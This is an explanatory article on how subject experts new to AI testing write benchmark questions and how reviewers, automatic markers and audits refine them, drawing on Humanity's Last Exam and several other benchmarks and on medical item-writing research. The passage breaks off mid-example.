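# Test questions for AI systems written by experts new to AI testing, and the reviewers who check them

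## How field experts and reviewers make a test question together

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that people use to measure and compare AI systems. *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), adds that a dataset and a metric count as a benchmark only once a community of researchers adopts them as a shared way of comparing methods.

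Many benchmarks look like exams, and the harder ones need authors who know a field thoroughly, such as a botanist or a scholar of Biblical Hebrew. An author may be one of a few dozen people alive who can answer their own question. Most of these experts have never written a test question for an AI system, and those who haven't are called newcomers here. Reviewers know the benchmark's rules and judge, correct or reject the questions that newcomers submit.

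### Why test builders went looking for experts

For some years, test builders could manage without experts new to AI testing because ordinary exam material was hard enough. The best-known benchmark from that period is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to advanced professional level. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading systems of the day already scored above 90% on MMLU. When every strong system scores that high, the test does little to tell them apart. A successor, MMLU-Pro, helped for a while by dropping easy questions and giving each remaining one ten answer options, which makes lucky guesses rarer.

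Borrowed exam questions have other drawbacks too. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources. Published questions may already be in a system's training data. They are also shaped by their original purpose. For example, pupils sit AIME, an American mathematics competition, without a calculator, so the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well a system handles large numbers. New questions avoid both problems, but no small team of machine-learning researchers could write graduate-level questions in immunology, musicology and chemical engineering.

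For GPQA (2023), short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, experts in biology, chemistry and physics wrote multiple-choice questions that people outside the field struggle to answer even when they can search the web. The test has since become too easy for AI systems. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks these systems, now lists GPQA's hardest subset among "legacy" evaluations on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

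Humanity's Last Exam extended the approach to the whole range of university subjects and some others, such as classical ballet. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, collected its 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics. The two organizations described much of their process in the long preprint by Phan and colleagues and in a *Nature* article, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

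### What a question consists of, and how a program marks it

A contributor to Humanity's Last Exam had to submit a question's wording, an answer key and a rationale together. The wording is nearly all that the AI system sees, though about 14% of the questions also include an image. The key is the answer that the writer records as correct, and an automatic marker compares the AI system's answer with it. In 24% of the questions the key is one of five or more options; in the rest it is a short exact answer such as a number, a name or a formula. The rationale is the writer's explanation of why the key is right. It is meant for the people who decide whether to trust the key, and neither the AI system nor the marker receives it.

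All of this requires a closed-ended question, which has a single definite answer that anyone could mark without judgement. A question that begins "Explain why..." is fine for a student, but it has no short answer that a program can check the reply against.

The simplest automatic marker compares two strings of characters. Bean and colleagues found such exact matching in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and in 40.7% it was the only measure. It breaks down when the system writes 0.5 and the key says 1/2. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam therefore gave the job to a second language model, o3-mini from OpenAI, and it goes like this:

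1. The system under test receives the question, along with an instruction to reply with an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%.
2. The marker receives the question, the whole reply and the answer key. It copies out the final answer, or records "None" if the reply contains no definite one.
3. The marker compares that answer with the key and returns "yes" if the two match, with a small margin of error for numerical problems. Any inconsistency or ambiguity means "no".
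4. The marker copies out the confidence as well. From these figures the organisers work out the calibration error, which is the gap between how confident a system says it is and how often it is right.

Phan and colleagues print an example that no comparison of characters could have handled. Writing $x$ for $\pi/n$, the key was

$$\frac{\cos x}{2(1+\cos x)}$$

and the system had answered

$$\frac{\cot x}{2\cot(x/2)}$$

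The marker used the identity $\cot(x/2) = (1+\cos x)/\sin x$, cancelled $\sin x$, and accepted the answer. The marker therefore needs some mathematics, but the organisers' instructions forbid it to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the key.

This means that if the answer key is wrong, a right answer is marked wrong, and the marking doesn't reveal the mistake. Someone has to catch it beforehand, by working through the rationale, or afterwards, in an audit (a check of a sample of accepted questions after the normal review). The leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, also warns that different marker models and prompts could give slightly different results on edge cases such as acceptable precision. If a question writer doesn't say how many decimal places she wants, the marker model in effect decides.

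### One question, from draft to audit

Writing a question for a machine marker takes two kinds of knowledge, and a person can have one without the other. The first is knowledge of the subject, including the right answer and the textbook shortcut that leads to a wrong one. The second is knowing how to write a question that a stranger can answer without asking what the writer meant. A professor may have set exams for thirty years without needing this second skill, because her students attended her lectures and she marks their scripts herself, giving credit for a sensible misreading. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the first round of review was mainly meant to help contributors with that skill, so that they could design questions that are closed-ended, robust and suitable for testing AI.

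In an invented example, a botanist who works on lilies drafts the question "What chromosome number does the endosperm have when a diploid lily is crossed with a tetraploid lily, and why?" (Endosperm is the tissue that feeds the embryo in a seed. A diploid plant has two sets of chromosomes in each cell, and a tetraploid plant has four.) Her answer key is "6x" (six sets). In her rationale, she explains that lilies differ from most flowering plants because three of the four nuclei that the mother plant produces for reproduction fuse into one. A diploid mother therefore contributes one set plus three, and pollen from a tetraploid father adds two more. The organisers' website then screens the question for difficulty by trying it on several current AI systems, and lets it through only if they fail. They all answer four sets, following the rule for most flowering plants, so the question goes to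 a reviewer, a biologist who has never worked on lilies. He points out that "and why" calls for an essay, and asks whether "6x", "hexaploid" and "72 chromosomes" would all count as correct. He also can't be sure which plant is the mother. This surprises the botanist, because people in her field name the seed parent first, but if the tetraploid were the mother, the answer would be nine sets.

She rewrites it: "A *Lilium* plant with 24 chromosomes (diploid) bears the seed, and one with 48 (tetraploid) supplies the pollen. Assuming normal meiosis and fertilisation, how many chromosomes does the first endosperm nucleus contain? Answer with a whole number." The key is now 72, and the "why" has moved to the rationale, with a reference. She tries the new wording on the AI systems in case it has made the question easier, and they answer 48. The organisers accept the question. Some months later an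 auditor works through it from scratch, also gets 48, and flags the key as wrong. The organisers pass the objection to the botanist, who sends a reference on the embryology of lilies. The auditor agrees, and the key stays at 72. Had the first draft gone into the benchmark, the auditor might have answered "nine sets" and been right on a fair reading of the words. A reference on lilies could not have settled that objection, because the problem was in the question's wording.

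Only the botanist could have supplied the fact that makes this question hard. The reviewer needed almost no botany to make the comments, and another botanist with the same habits as the first might well have missed the one about the mother plant. But the reviewer took the 72 on trust. That was normal in Humanity's Last Exam, where reviewers did not have to verify a rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes. After their own audits, the organisers estimated that experts dispute about 15% of the public answer keys.

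### What a right answer is evidence of

An AI system that answers "72" has got one question about lilies right, but people who quote benchmark scores usually want to conclude something much broader, for instance that the system reasons like an expert. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The "construct" is the ability itself. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts mathematical reasoning, which one can only infer from performance on tasks, with a person's height, which one can measure directly. The inference is stronger if scores on different tests of the same ability rise and fall together, and if they don't track scores on tests of other abilities. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark.

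A badly worded question is unfair, and it also distorts what the score measures. If the lily question doesn't say which plant is the mother, a system may fail it because it doesn't follow a convention among botanists, and the failure will be counted as ignorance of botany. Answer formats cause a similar problem. The same review found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a specific output format that can itself be difficult for a model.

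Screening questions for difficulty distorts scores. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, but it was one of the systems the organisers used for screening, so contributors had kept the questions it failed. (It scored above zero largely because models don't give the same answer every time.) The *Nature* article acknowledges that the low scores are partly by design. They were decent evidence that hard questions still existed, but rather poor evidence of how much GPT-4o knew. Later systems took no part in the screening, and the best score on the Scale Labs leaderboard is now about 55%.

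Even a set of flawless questions can combine abilities that a reader would want measured separately. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Humanity's Last Exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version from the same organisers with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 68% and GPT-6 Astra second with 64%, but both scored 78% on reasoning. They differed only on knowledge, where Opus scored 58% and Astra 50%, so anyone who took the totals as a ranking of reasoning ability would have been wrong. All of these questions are also closed-ended. The organisers say that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would show expert-level performance on such questions but would not by itself suggest an ability to do autonomous research.

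How much we can conclude from any of these scores therefore depends a good deal on the people who write and review the questions. Who are the newcomers, and why do they take part? What makes an expert's question usable, which faults do reviewers catch, and why do they miss others? How often do qualified people still disagree about the answer key after everyone has given their view? Do AI systems' answers change once a reviewer has repaired a question? Does the way these systems handle a newcomer's unconventional wording reveal anything about how they treat ordinary users, who don't know the conventions either? And if AI systems can now check questions themselves, what does an expert reviewer still add?

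## Who the newcomers are and why they take part

A newcomer is an expert with little experience of writing test questions for AI systems, however often they use those systems. A professor of Assyriology who has never opened a chatbot is a newcomer. So is a physics graduate student who uses one every day to check his derivations. He has learned where chatbots tend to make mistakes, but he has never had to settle an answer key in advance or guess how an automatic marker will treat "about 3 metres". A pharmacologist writing her hundredth paid question for a data company is no longer a newcomer.

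It is hard to say exactly when a writer stops being a newcomer, but a useful test is whether she can predict what a reviewer will object to. This is more useful than counting her as experienced after her first question, because she can write a question and learn nothing from it. Newcomers learn by getting their questions back with corrections, until they start making those corrections before they submit. Someone with five annotated rejections might therefore pass the test when someone who has written a hundred questions and never heard what became of them might not. The skill is also partly specific to each benchmark, so a writer who knows one benchmark's conventions for multiple-choice questions has more to learn when another requires a number to three significant figures.

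### The open call for Humanity's Last Exam

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Scale AI, advertised for questions in September 2024, with a deadline of 1 November. Both posted the call on their websites as *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, and Scale AI's version (2024) adds detailed prize terms. Anyone could submit. Each of the top 50 questions would earn $5,000 and each of the next 500 would earn $500, so half of the $500,000 pool would go to the top 50. Everyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the resulting paper, with names listed higher for people who had more questions accepted.

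There were 550 prizes for 2,500 public questions and a further private set, so more than three-quarters of the accepted questions earned no money. For most contributors, the reward was authorship. Phan and colleagues credit the combination of prizes and authorship with attracting qualified people. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, with ties to more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. That averages about two people per institution, so a handful of departments cannot have written the exam.

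It was also cheap. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2024), in *Building GenAI Benchmarks*, point out that an hour of a crowdworker's time costs $15–30, while lawyers can charge clients upwards of $1,000. Test builders who have to pay expert rates end up with smaller datasets, and often can't afford a second expert to catch the first one's mistakes. At $1,000 an hour, the whole prize pool would have bought 500 hours of work, or 12 minutes for each public question. (Most academics cost less than a lawyer, but the organisers would still have struggled to commission 2,500 questions at market rates.)

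An open call selects for people who hear about it, have free weeks before the deadline, and like the idea of beating a machine or joining a long author list. It selects much less for credentials. The organisers "strongly encouraged" writers to be PhD students or above, or to have at least five years in a technical industry job, but did not require it. They gave this advice because, while preparing the exam, they had found that questions by undergraduates tended to be too easy for the models. CAIS added a rule of thumb that a question is probably too easy if a randomly chosen undergraduate can understand what is being asked.

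The organisers published no figures with that remark, so it is hard to know how strong the tendency was. The remark also concerns only difficulty. An undergraduate's question might be clear and have a correct answer key but still be useless for this exam because every model gets it right.

### Learning the rules by playing against the models

The fullest account by a contributor of what writing for the exam was like is a blog post, also called *Humanity's last exam*, by Cesare Giulio Ardito, a mathematician at the University of Manchester. He heard about the project on Twitter at the end of September and gives three reasons for joining. The prizes and authorship were definite. The organisers seemed to want the best questions, whereas other projects had wanted as many as possible. And the website was pleasant to use. When he typed in a question, it went to three basic models, and if all three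 failed, it went to two advanced ones. This gave him free access to several paid systems.

The guidelines were fairly general, so Ardito made his own rule that every answer had to be a single whole number. He then drew questions from successive stages of his education. He began with group theory at the level of a good undergraduate, and the models solved it. The basic models often failed on questions from his master's notes, but o1, then OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model, tended to solve them at the first attempt. He finally had some success with his doctoral subject, modular representation theory, though the models still worked out many of the answers.

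Ardito thinks his doctoral material was rarer than his master's material, but not harder. He tried a series of questions on Galois theory, and none passed the screening. He had expected the models to struggle with them because similar-looking problems can have very different answers. He guesses that Galois theory is common in the training data and that computations from his own area of algebra are not. If he is right, contributors learned from the screening to look for obscure topics at least as much as for difficult ones.

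When a model reached a right answer by bad reasoning, he also tried writing a similar question on which the same guess would be wrong. This worked once and produced one of his two accepted questions. In three cases a model gave a better answer than the one he had in mind, which suggests that the screening also helped some writers check their own work.

An economist's account, *Writing Humanity's Last Exam*, tells a similar story about difficulty. The author was used to free chatbots and found the paid models much harder to beat. Often several would fail and one would succeed. But this contributor also learned a rule that the models couldn't teach. The economist's son suggested asking for hyperfactorials, which are products of the form

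$$1^1 \times 2^2 \times 3^3 \times \cdots \times n^n$$

They found fairly small values of $n$ for which every model answered incorrectly. The human judges rejected the question as too simple, since the exam excluded straightforward calculations even when all the models got them wrong. The economist submitted a later question, which the organisers accepted, with a note to the judges explaining why it wasn't too simple. By the test suggested above, the economist had nearly stopped being a newcomer by then.

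Not everyone got that kind of lesson. *Some Notes on Humanity's Last Exam* is by a contributor who submitted two multiple-choice questions in materials science. One went into the exam. The other drew on false ideas that had circulated in the literature before researchers corrected them. That sounds like a promising source of hard questions, but the organisers didn't accept this one, and the contributor never found out why and so remained almost as new to AI testing as before.

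Contributors sometimes misunderstood the rules. The economist believed that the organisers would consider a question only if every model failed it. According to Phan and colleagues, the requirement for multiple-choice questions was looser, and the models only had to do worse on average than random guessing.

These accounts all come from people who had at least one question accepted. People who tried for a week and gave up are less likely to blog about it, and there must have been many of them, since the website logged over 70,000 attempts and only about 13,000 produced a question that beat the models and went on to reviewers. After each attempt, contributors learned within moments whether the models could answer the question. They did not learn whether the question was clear, because a model's failure looks the same whether the question is ambiguous or hard. A newcomer could therefore get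 feedback dozens of times on how to beat a model before getting any on how to word a question, and the prizes rewarded beating the models more visibly than clear wording.

### Laboratories, a university course and a talent network

Other benchmarks have found their experts in other ways, and got rather different questions.

Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) recruited whole research groups to write *BioEVAL*, a test of bioengineering. Twenty-two groups in North America, Europe and Asia wrote 608 items, of which 380 were multiple-choice questions. A subfield counted only if at least two independent groups took part, and each group reviewed its own items before the central team saw them. Recruiting whole groups makes each laboratory answerable for what its members write and gives first-time writers colleagues who know both the subject and the assignment, but it probably also favours well-connected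 laboratories. The items come from research scenarios and experimental practice. Many were not very hard for AI systems, and the best accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was 90%. Most would not have won a prize in the Humanity's Last Exam competition, though they may be closer to what bioengineers want to know about a model.

At Peking University, the question writers were undergraduates. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes QuestBench, a set of 256 questions in the humanities and social sciences by 85 students, whom the organisers recruited with the help of course instructors. The students had completed advanced coursework in their fields. The questions are for "deep research" systems, which search the web, read what they find and write an answer with sources. Part of the aim was to teach the students how to judge such answers. Each question had to meet five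 requirements:

- It needs specialised knowledge that an educated outsider lacks.
- Its answer lies in a specialised source.
- It has one answer, with clear marking criteria and documented sources.
- Its author records how a simple first version grew into the final one.
- It has no shortcuts, such as a solution already online or a name that gives the answer away.

Thirteen systems passed only 16.85% of the questions on average. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 57.58%. These 2026 systems were far stronger than the ones for which undergraduates, two years earlier, had failed to write hard questions.

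That is partly a counterexample to the organisers' remark about undergraduates, but the two tasks differ. In QuestBench a student can make a question hard by knowing that the answer depends on one edition of a text or one version of a statute, and a third-year law student may know that as well as a professor does. Humanity's Last Exam required questions whose difficulty does not depend on searching, which favours people who have spent years on a subject. The Peking students also had a written protocol and classmates who tried to find flaws in their questions. A low pass rate is also weaker evidence than it seems, since faulty questions produce one too. The remark seems fair as a warning about undergraduates who submit closed-book questions with little guidance, but wrong as a general claim about what undergraduates can write.

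The last route is to hire people. Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) recruited 31 life scientists for *VIALS* through the talent network of Handshake, the company that made the benchmark. Of the 31, 87% had doctoral-level training and 74% had worked in industry research for more than six years. All had passed a qualification assessment, and they wrote and reviewed only within their own areas. They produced 161 questions about images such as gel blots and plasmid maps. When the organisers were short of one type of image, they asked the relevant experts for more. Organisers who depend on volunteers can ask too, but they have less influence over what the volunteers do.

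Hiring seems to have changed what the questions were about. Handshake had experts rate the images without telling them which benchmark each came from. The experts judged that 63% of the VIALS images looked like professional work, compared with 22% of those in 118 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They also said they saw a third of the VIALS image types at least weekly, compared with 14% for the other set. Handshake has an interest in that result, and Humanity's Last Exam was never meant to imitate work in a biotech company. The direction of the difference is still believable, because academics who volunteer for something called an exam will tend to write exam questions.

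### Does a question need an expert author?

All this recruiting rests on an argument that people seldom spell out:

1. A question that tests expert ability must have an answer that outsiders can't easily find or work out.
2. Whoever writes it has to know that answer, and know the field well enough to be sure that no other answer is equally good.
3. People get that kind of knowledge by working in the field.
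4. So only people who work in a field can write good questions for it.

There is decent support for the claim that outsiders lack something important. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a team at an American university for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025 while it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. One of the researchers joined the team and spent 70.8 hours observing it. The three developers first drew up their own criteria for a good answer from best-practice guides on the web, and then realised that the criteria were generic. One of them estimated that their own criteria would get them to six out of ten and that experts could raise this to about nine. (That is a developer's guess about a single project, so the numbers don't mean much.)

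But the premises show only that someone with field knowledge has to take part, not that she should choose the wording. The botanist, for example, knew lilies but didn't say which plant was the mother.

The same ethnographic study found that experts struggled with this part of the job. In three workshops, the developers asked specialists in teaching to improve the criteria that a language model would use to rate the chatbot's answers. Several specialists kept judging the chatbot instead of the criteria, and one said it took a while to work out what they were evaluating. The specialists began to understand the automatic rater when they saw sample scores with its explanations. One wanted to edit a criterion and watch the scores change at once, but the team had no tool for that. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam did have a similar tool, at least for difficulty, and much of Ardito's account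 is about what he learned from using it.

The specialists' motives were different too. They took part out of curiosity, because they had time and were paid, and above all because they trusted their own university. They said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial project. One was still uneasy, saying of the simulated lecturer whose questions the experts answered, "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks". People also found the simulator tiring, and the same expert could manage only two or three conversations at a sitting. Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts exactly how a project will use their knowledge and offering recognition such as authorship. Humanity's Last Exam offered authorship, and many academics contributed even though one of its two organisers was a company. The economist who wrote about the exam remarked that the prize pool had seemed incredibly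 generous until Scale AI sold a 49% stake to Meta for $14.8 billion. We can't tell from one team at one university how common either attitude is.

Recent proposals for building benchmarks mostly avoid the overstated conclusion. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, argues that domain experts should write tasks "and/or" specify them, so an expert could supply the facts and the standard of success while someone else writes the question. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on jobs, says domain experts should lead and should define acceptable work and meaningful failure, but that they and the evaluation engineers should also learn from each other.

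*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), one of the benchmarks Steunebrink uses as an illustration, is one example of such a division of labour. It contains 100 programming tasks, each a change request by a practising engineer for a real software project. The marking reflects the engineers' knowledge, since it includes conditions that a project's maintainer would insist on before accepting the change. Before a task is released, its marking program must give the engineer's own solution a score of 1.0 and the untouched project a score of 0. Written questions in botany or history have no equally mechanical check.

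A second expert can help find faults in a question. For tests in medicine and law, the makers of the Russian assistant Alice AI had experts look for mistakes in AI answers to real users' queries and turn them into questions. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), another expert then answered each question without seeing the answer key, and a third dealt with any disagreement. About 20% of the first versions needed correction, often because the wording was ambiguous or a condition was missing. That figure includes some wrong answers as well as bad wording, so it doesn't measure only how badly experts write. But every question writer was an expert in the subject, and a missing condition is usually something the writer knew but forgot to include.

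### What medical schools learned about training question writers

Medical schools have had the same problem for decades. They need a steady supply of new exam questions, called items, and get them from lecturers and hospital doctors who know medicine well but may never have learned to write items. These writers are in much the same position as newcomers to AI benchmarks, except that they test students rather than AI systems. Karthikeyan, O'Connor and Hu (2019), in *Barriers and facilitators to writing quality items for medical school assessments*, searched the research on the subject and found 13 studies that met their criteria.

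Jozefowicz and colleagues (2002) made the most direct comparison. They collected 555 items from the exams of three American medical schools. Some of the writers had training from the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), whose item-writing guide is probably the best known in the field, and the others had no formal training. Raters scored every item. Quality was low overall, but the trained writers' items scored higher by a statistically significant margin.

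The raters had also had NBME training, so they may have favoured items in the style they knew. Karthikeyan and colleagues don't count this as a flaw, because they define a good item as one that follows the accepted guidelines. Under that definition, the finding shows little more than that people who have learned the guidelines follow them, and it leaves open whether the items measure students' knowledge any better. The study also compared different people at one point in time, and lecturers who go for training may have been more careful writers to begin with.

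Students' exam results can help show whether an item works without relying on a rater's taste. Students who do well on the whole exam should get a working item right more often than students who do badly, and the discrimination index measures how much more often. Abdulghani, Ahmad and colleagues (2015), in *Faculty development programs improve the quality of Multiple Choice Questions items' writing*, compared exams in three courses in the year before and the year after a two-day workshop for 25 new staff members. The index improved significantly in all three courses. A follow-up from 2012 to 2015 found further improvement and fewer flawed items each year, although it did not account for staff turnover. Naeem and colleagues (2012) found that items scored higher on a quality checklist after a week-long workshop.

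None of these studies is a randomised trial. Most of the training studies compare one group before and after training, and some participants had volunteered, so they wanted to improve. Karthikeyan and colleagues list the gain in discrimination after a series of workshops in Thailand as significant in their table but non-significant in their text. Even so, ratings and exam statistics mostly agree, which would be a surprising coincidence, so training probably helps. Nobody knows how much it would help a botanist who writes one question for an AI system.

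A written guide seems to help less. Downing (2002) found that about one in three items on a basic science exam was flawed, even though the writers had guidelines available. Experience of exams isn't a full substitute for training either. Holsgrove and Elzubeir (1998) asked 70 British medical examiners, all of whom wrote or approved multiple-choice questions, what common words in those questions meant. For "always", 51 of them said 100% of the time, and three said 80%. An item that was clear to the examiner who wrote it could have meant something different to another.

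A medical school with a few dozen question writers on its staff can run training workshops, though with difficulty. *Comparison of medical student performance in summative undergraduate paediatric examinations* states that formal training improves questions, but that a large group of doctors outside the faculty would be unlikely to agree to it. *Motivations of assessment item writers in medical programs*, an interview study, recommends online sessions that busy clinicians can watch when it suits them. It also found that peer review encouraged people to write because it gave them a sense of working with others. Humanity's Last Exam had contributors all over the world, many of whom would write only one or two questions, so a two-day workshop for all of them would have been impractical. The organisers gave contributors a page of instructions and some examples, and left the rest of the teaching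 to the reviewers.

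## What makes an expert's question usable as a test question

The instructions for Humanity's Last Exam contain about eight rules on the form and content of a question. Rules like these are a benchmark's conventions, and they are meant to prevent different problems. Some prevent a system from getting no credit for a right answer, which happens when the answer key is wrong or is only one of several defensible answers. Others keep out questions that need a person to read the system's answer and decide whether it matches the key. Others only keep out questions that are too easy. "What is the capital of France?" has a correct key and any program can mark it, so it would be a good question for a benchmark that didn't need to be hard.

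### Keeping the answer key right

The most basic convention is that a question has one definite answer. "Which composer had the most influence on film music?" breaks it, because the answer key would only record the writer's opinion. Phan and colleagues told reviewers to discard all questions about what is ethical. In philosophy and psychology, reviewers usually looked in the rationale for a book, a paper or a standard theory.

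When scholars dispute the answer to a question, the writer can sometimes make it usable by naming the authorities to follow. One of the exam's published samples asks for the closed syllables in a verse of Psalm 104, based on research by Geoffrey Khan and other named scholars of Hebrew pronunciation. This leaves less room for argument, but the question is now partly about what those scholars think, and it would fail if they disagreed with each other. The writer can also offer several options and ask for the most plausible. Phan and colleagues found that they had to explain this design to the people auditing the exam, who would otherwise have looked for a perfect answer. An AI system presumably needs the same explanation, which it gets only if the writer puts "most plausible" in the question.

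The second convention is to state every assumption that the answer depends on. "At what temperature does water boil?" leaves out the pressure. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierScience*, a science benchmark from OpenAI, required writers to supply all the variables, units and information that the final answer uses. One of their sample problems asks where a small mass can sit in equilibrium near two larger ones that orbit each other. The exact position is messy, so the writer tells the system to keep only the constant term and the term in $\alpha$, which is one body's share of the combined mass of the two larger ones. The key is then

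$$x = -R\left(1 + \tfrac{5}{12}\alpha\right)$$

where $R$ is the distance between the two. Without that instruction, a system that worked out more terms would be more accurate than the key, and the marker might reject its answer.

Writers also have to explain non-standard jargon. A sample question in computer science asks which classes of graphs are "well-behaved", and it would be unanswerable if the writer hadn't first defined the term. Experts find this convention hard to follow because they may not notice that a word is jargon. (A made-up term is easier to spot than an ordinary word with a special meaning in one field.)

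A question needs a date if its answer can change. The answer to "What is the minimum age for marriage in England?" was 16, with parental consent, until February 2023, and has been 18 since. Phan and colleagues suggested adding "as of 2024" to questions about law. The date also keeps the answer key correct after publication, since people may use a benchmark for years.

### Letting a program do the marking

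Questions may not ask for proofs or explanations, mainly because answers are marked automatically. "Prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers" is a precise request, and any mathematician can tell whether a proof is correct, but the reviewers' instructions treat such requests as grounds for rejection.

For the same reason, answers have to be short and in a fixed format. Numerical answers should have at most two or three decimals. A sample chemistry question is about the steps by which a chain-like molecule folds into rings, and its writer specifies the notation "[nπ]-con" or "[nπ]-dis", where n is a number of electrons. Without a set notation, one system might write "conrotatory, eight electrons" and another might describe the motion in words, and the marker would have to know enough chemistry to recognize that both could be right.

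This convention also affects which subjects a benchmark covers. Wang and colleagues have more physics and chemistry than biology among their short-answer questions because questions that end in a number or an expression are easier to write in those two subjects. A low share of biology in such a test therefore reflects how answers are marked, not how important biology is.

### Keeping the question hard

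A question for Humanity's Last Exam should not be one that a simple web search can answer, such as "What is the melting point of caffeine?" The organisers allowed questions whose answers are in research papers, journals or books. After the release, they looked for searchable questions by testing models on the questions with and without search tools. If a model got a question right only with search, a person checked it, and the organisers removed it if the answer was easy to find.

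Questions must also be original, so a writer can't copy a textbook exercise that an AI system may have seen in training. The organisers accepted new combinations of published information, as well as results from a writer's unpublished research.

These two conventions conflict with the ones that protect the answer key. Fewer people can check an answer as it gets harder to find, and only the writer may be able to check an unpublished result. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that outside reviewers often struggle to verify questions based on a contributor's own experiments. If a benchmark doesn't need to be very hard, its builders can avoid much of this problem by letting writers use answers from the standard references.

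### How much do badly written questions change scores?

Most of these conventions are older than AI benchmarks. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, took three kinds of flaw from educational testing and built a toolkit that uses language models to find them in multiple-choice questions. The flaws are:

- Contamination, which means that the question and its answer already appear online.
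- Shortcuts, which are clues in the answer options that let a system guess without reading the question.
- Writing errors, which are breaches of 19 rules that researchers had used in 2006 to assess nursing exams. The rules cover such things as vague terms, implausible wrong options and more than one right option.

In the shortcut test, three models see only the options, choose an answer, and then guess the question. If the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might choose the can because it is the only drink. It might also infer that the question is probably about recycling, and choose the can for a good reason. Balepur and colleagues count a shortcut only when the models choose correctly but guess the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this rule cut the apparent rate of shortcuts from 83% to 6%.

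The toolkit was checked against 8,042 human judgements. The best model for finding writing errors in AI benchmarks agreed with people 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "no error". The toolkit is therefore useful for assessing a whole benchmark but not very reliable for judging a single question.

Balepur and colleagues then ran it on 12 benchmarks and tested ten AI systems. On average, the systems scored 75% on questions that broke at least two writing rules and 84% on the rest. They scored lower on the flawed questions in all 11 benchmarks that had both kinds. In the twelfth, HellaSwag, every question broke at least two rules. On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, the scores were 45% on the flawed questions and 57% on the rest. Removing the flawed questions also changed the ranking of the systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from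 second to fourth, a larger change than removing the same number of questions at random would explain.

The results for contamination are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. On average, systems scored slightly higher on questions that were already online, but in eight of the 12 benchmarks they scored slightly lower on those questions. The higher average comes from a few benchmarks with large differences, such as MMLU, where systems scored 85% on questions already online and 75% on the others.

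Even for writing errors, these comparisons are between different questions. Badly written questions may also be about harder topics, or their writers may have been less careful and got more of the keys wrong. Some of the 19 rules, such as putting numerical options in ascending order, exist for the comfort of students, and breaking them probably has little effect on a language model. But the most common errors were unclear questions and implausible wrong options, and an unclear question could plausibly lower a system's score.

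A question can end up with more than one right option, as happened in MMLU-Pro. Its builders used a language model to write extra wrong options for existing MMLU questions. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, and the keyed answer is "zero". The model added "does not change", which is also correct. Systems split their answers between the two, which made the question look harder than it was. The toolkit found more than one right option in 10% of the MMLU questions and 22% of those in MMLU-Pro.

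Balepur and colleagues also surveyed 39 papers from 2013 to 2025 that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks. Of these, 23% reported no quality control, and 49% did not compare the quality of their questions with that of other datasets. Several of the papers that reported no quality control took their questions from human exams and assumed the questions were good. This was partly reasonable, because benchmarks built from student exams had fewer writing errors than those written by crowdworkers or models, but the exam questions also had flaws.

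### A colleague's question, rewritten

Guha and colleagues give an example of an everyday legal question: "Can I be fired for telling my coworker my salary?" Suppose that an employment lawyer in Ohio has a client with this problem, and asks the colleague at the next desk, "Can they fire her for telling a coworker what she earns?" The colleague knows where they practise and has heard about the client, so he can start answering at once. As a test question it fails in at least four ways:

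1. It leaves out the facts that decide the answer. The main federal law, the National Labor Relations Act, protects most private-sector employees who discuss their pay with each other, but not supervisors, farm labourers or independent contractors. Some states have their own laws as well.
2. "Can" might mean "does the law allow it?" or "would they get away with it?", and a practising lawyer may well mean the second.
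3. It has no date. For example, people working for federal contractors had additional protection under an executive order until 2025.
4. An honest reply would begin "It depends" and go on for a paragraph. If the lawyer insists on yes or no, a system that knows no law will be right half the time.

She might first try listing five workers and asking how many of them the Act protects. Suppose the right answer is two. A system that wrongly included one worker and wrongly left out another would also answer "two", and the marker would accept it. Phan and colleagues encouraged contributors to change a question when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and here the remedy is to ask which workers the Act protects:

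> Apply only the US National Labor Relations Act, as in force on 1 January 2024. Each person below worked for a large private company in the United States and told a coworker what they earned, so that the two could ask for a pay rise together. The company ended their work for that reason alone.
>
> A. A supermarket cashier who does not belong to a union.
> B. A warehouse manager with the power to hire and dismiss staff.
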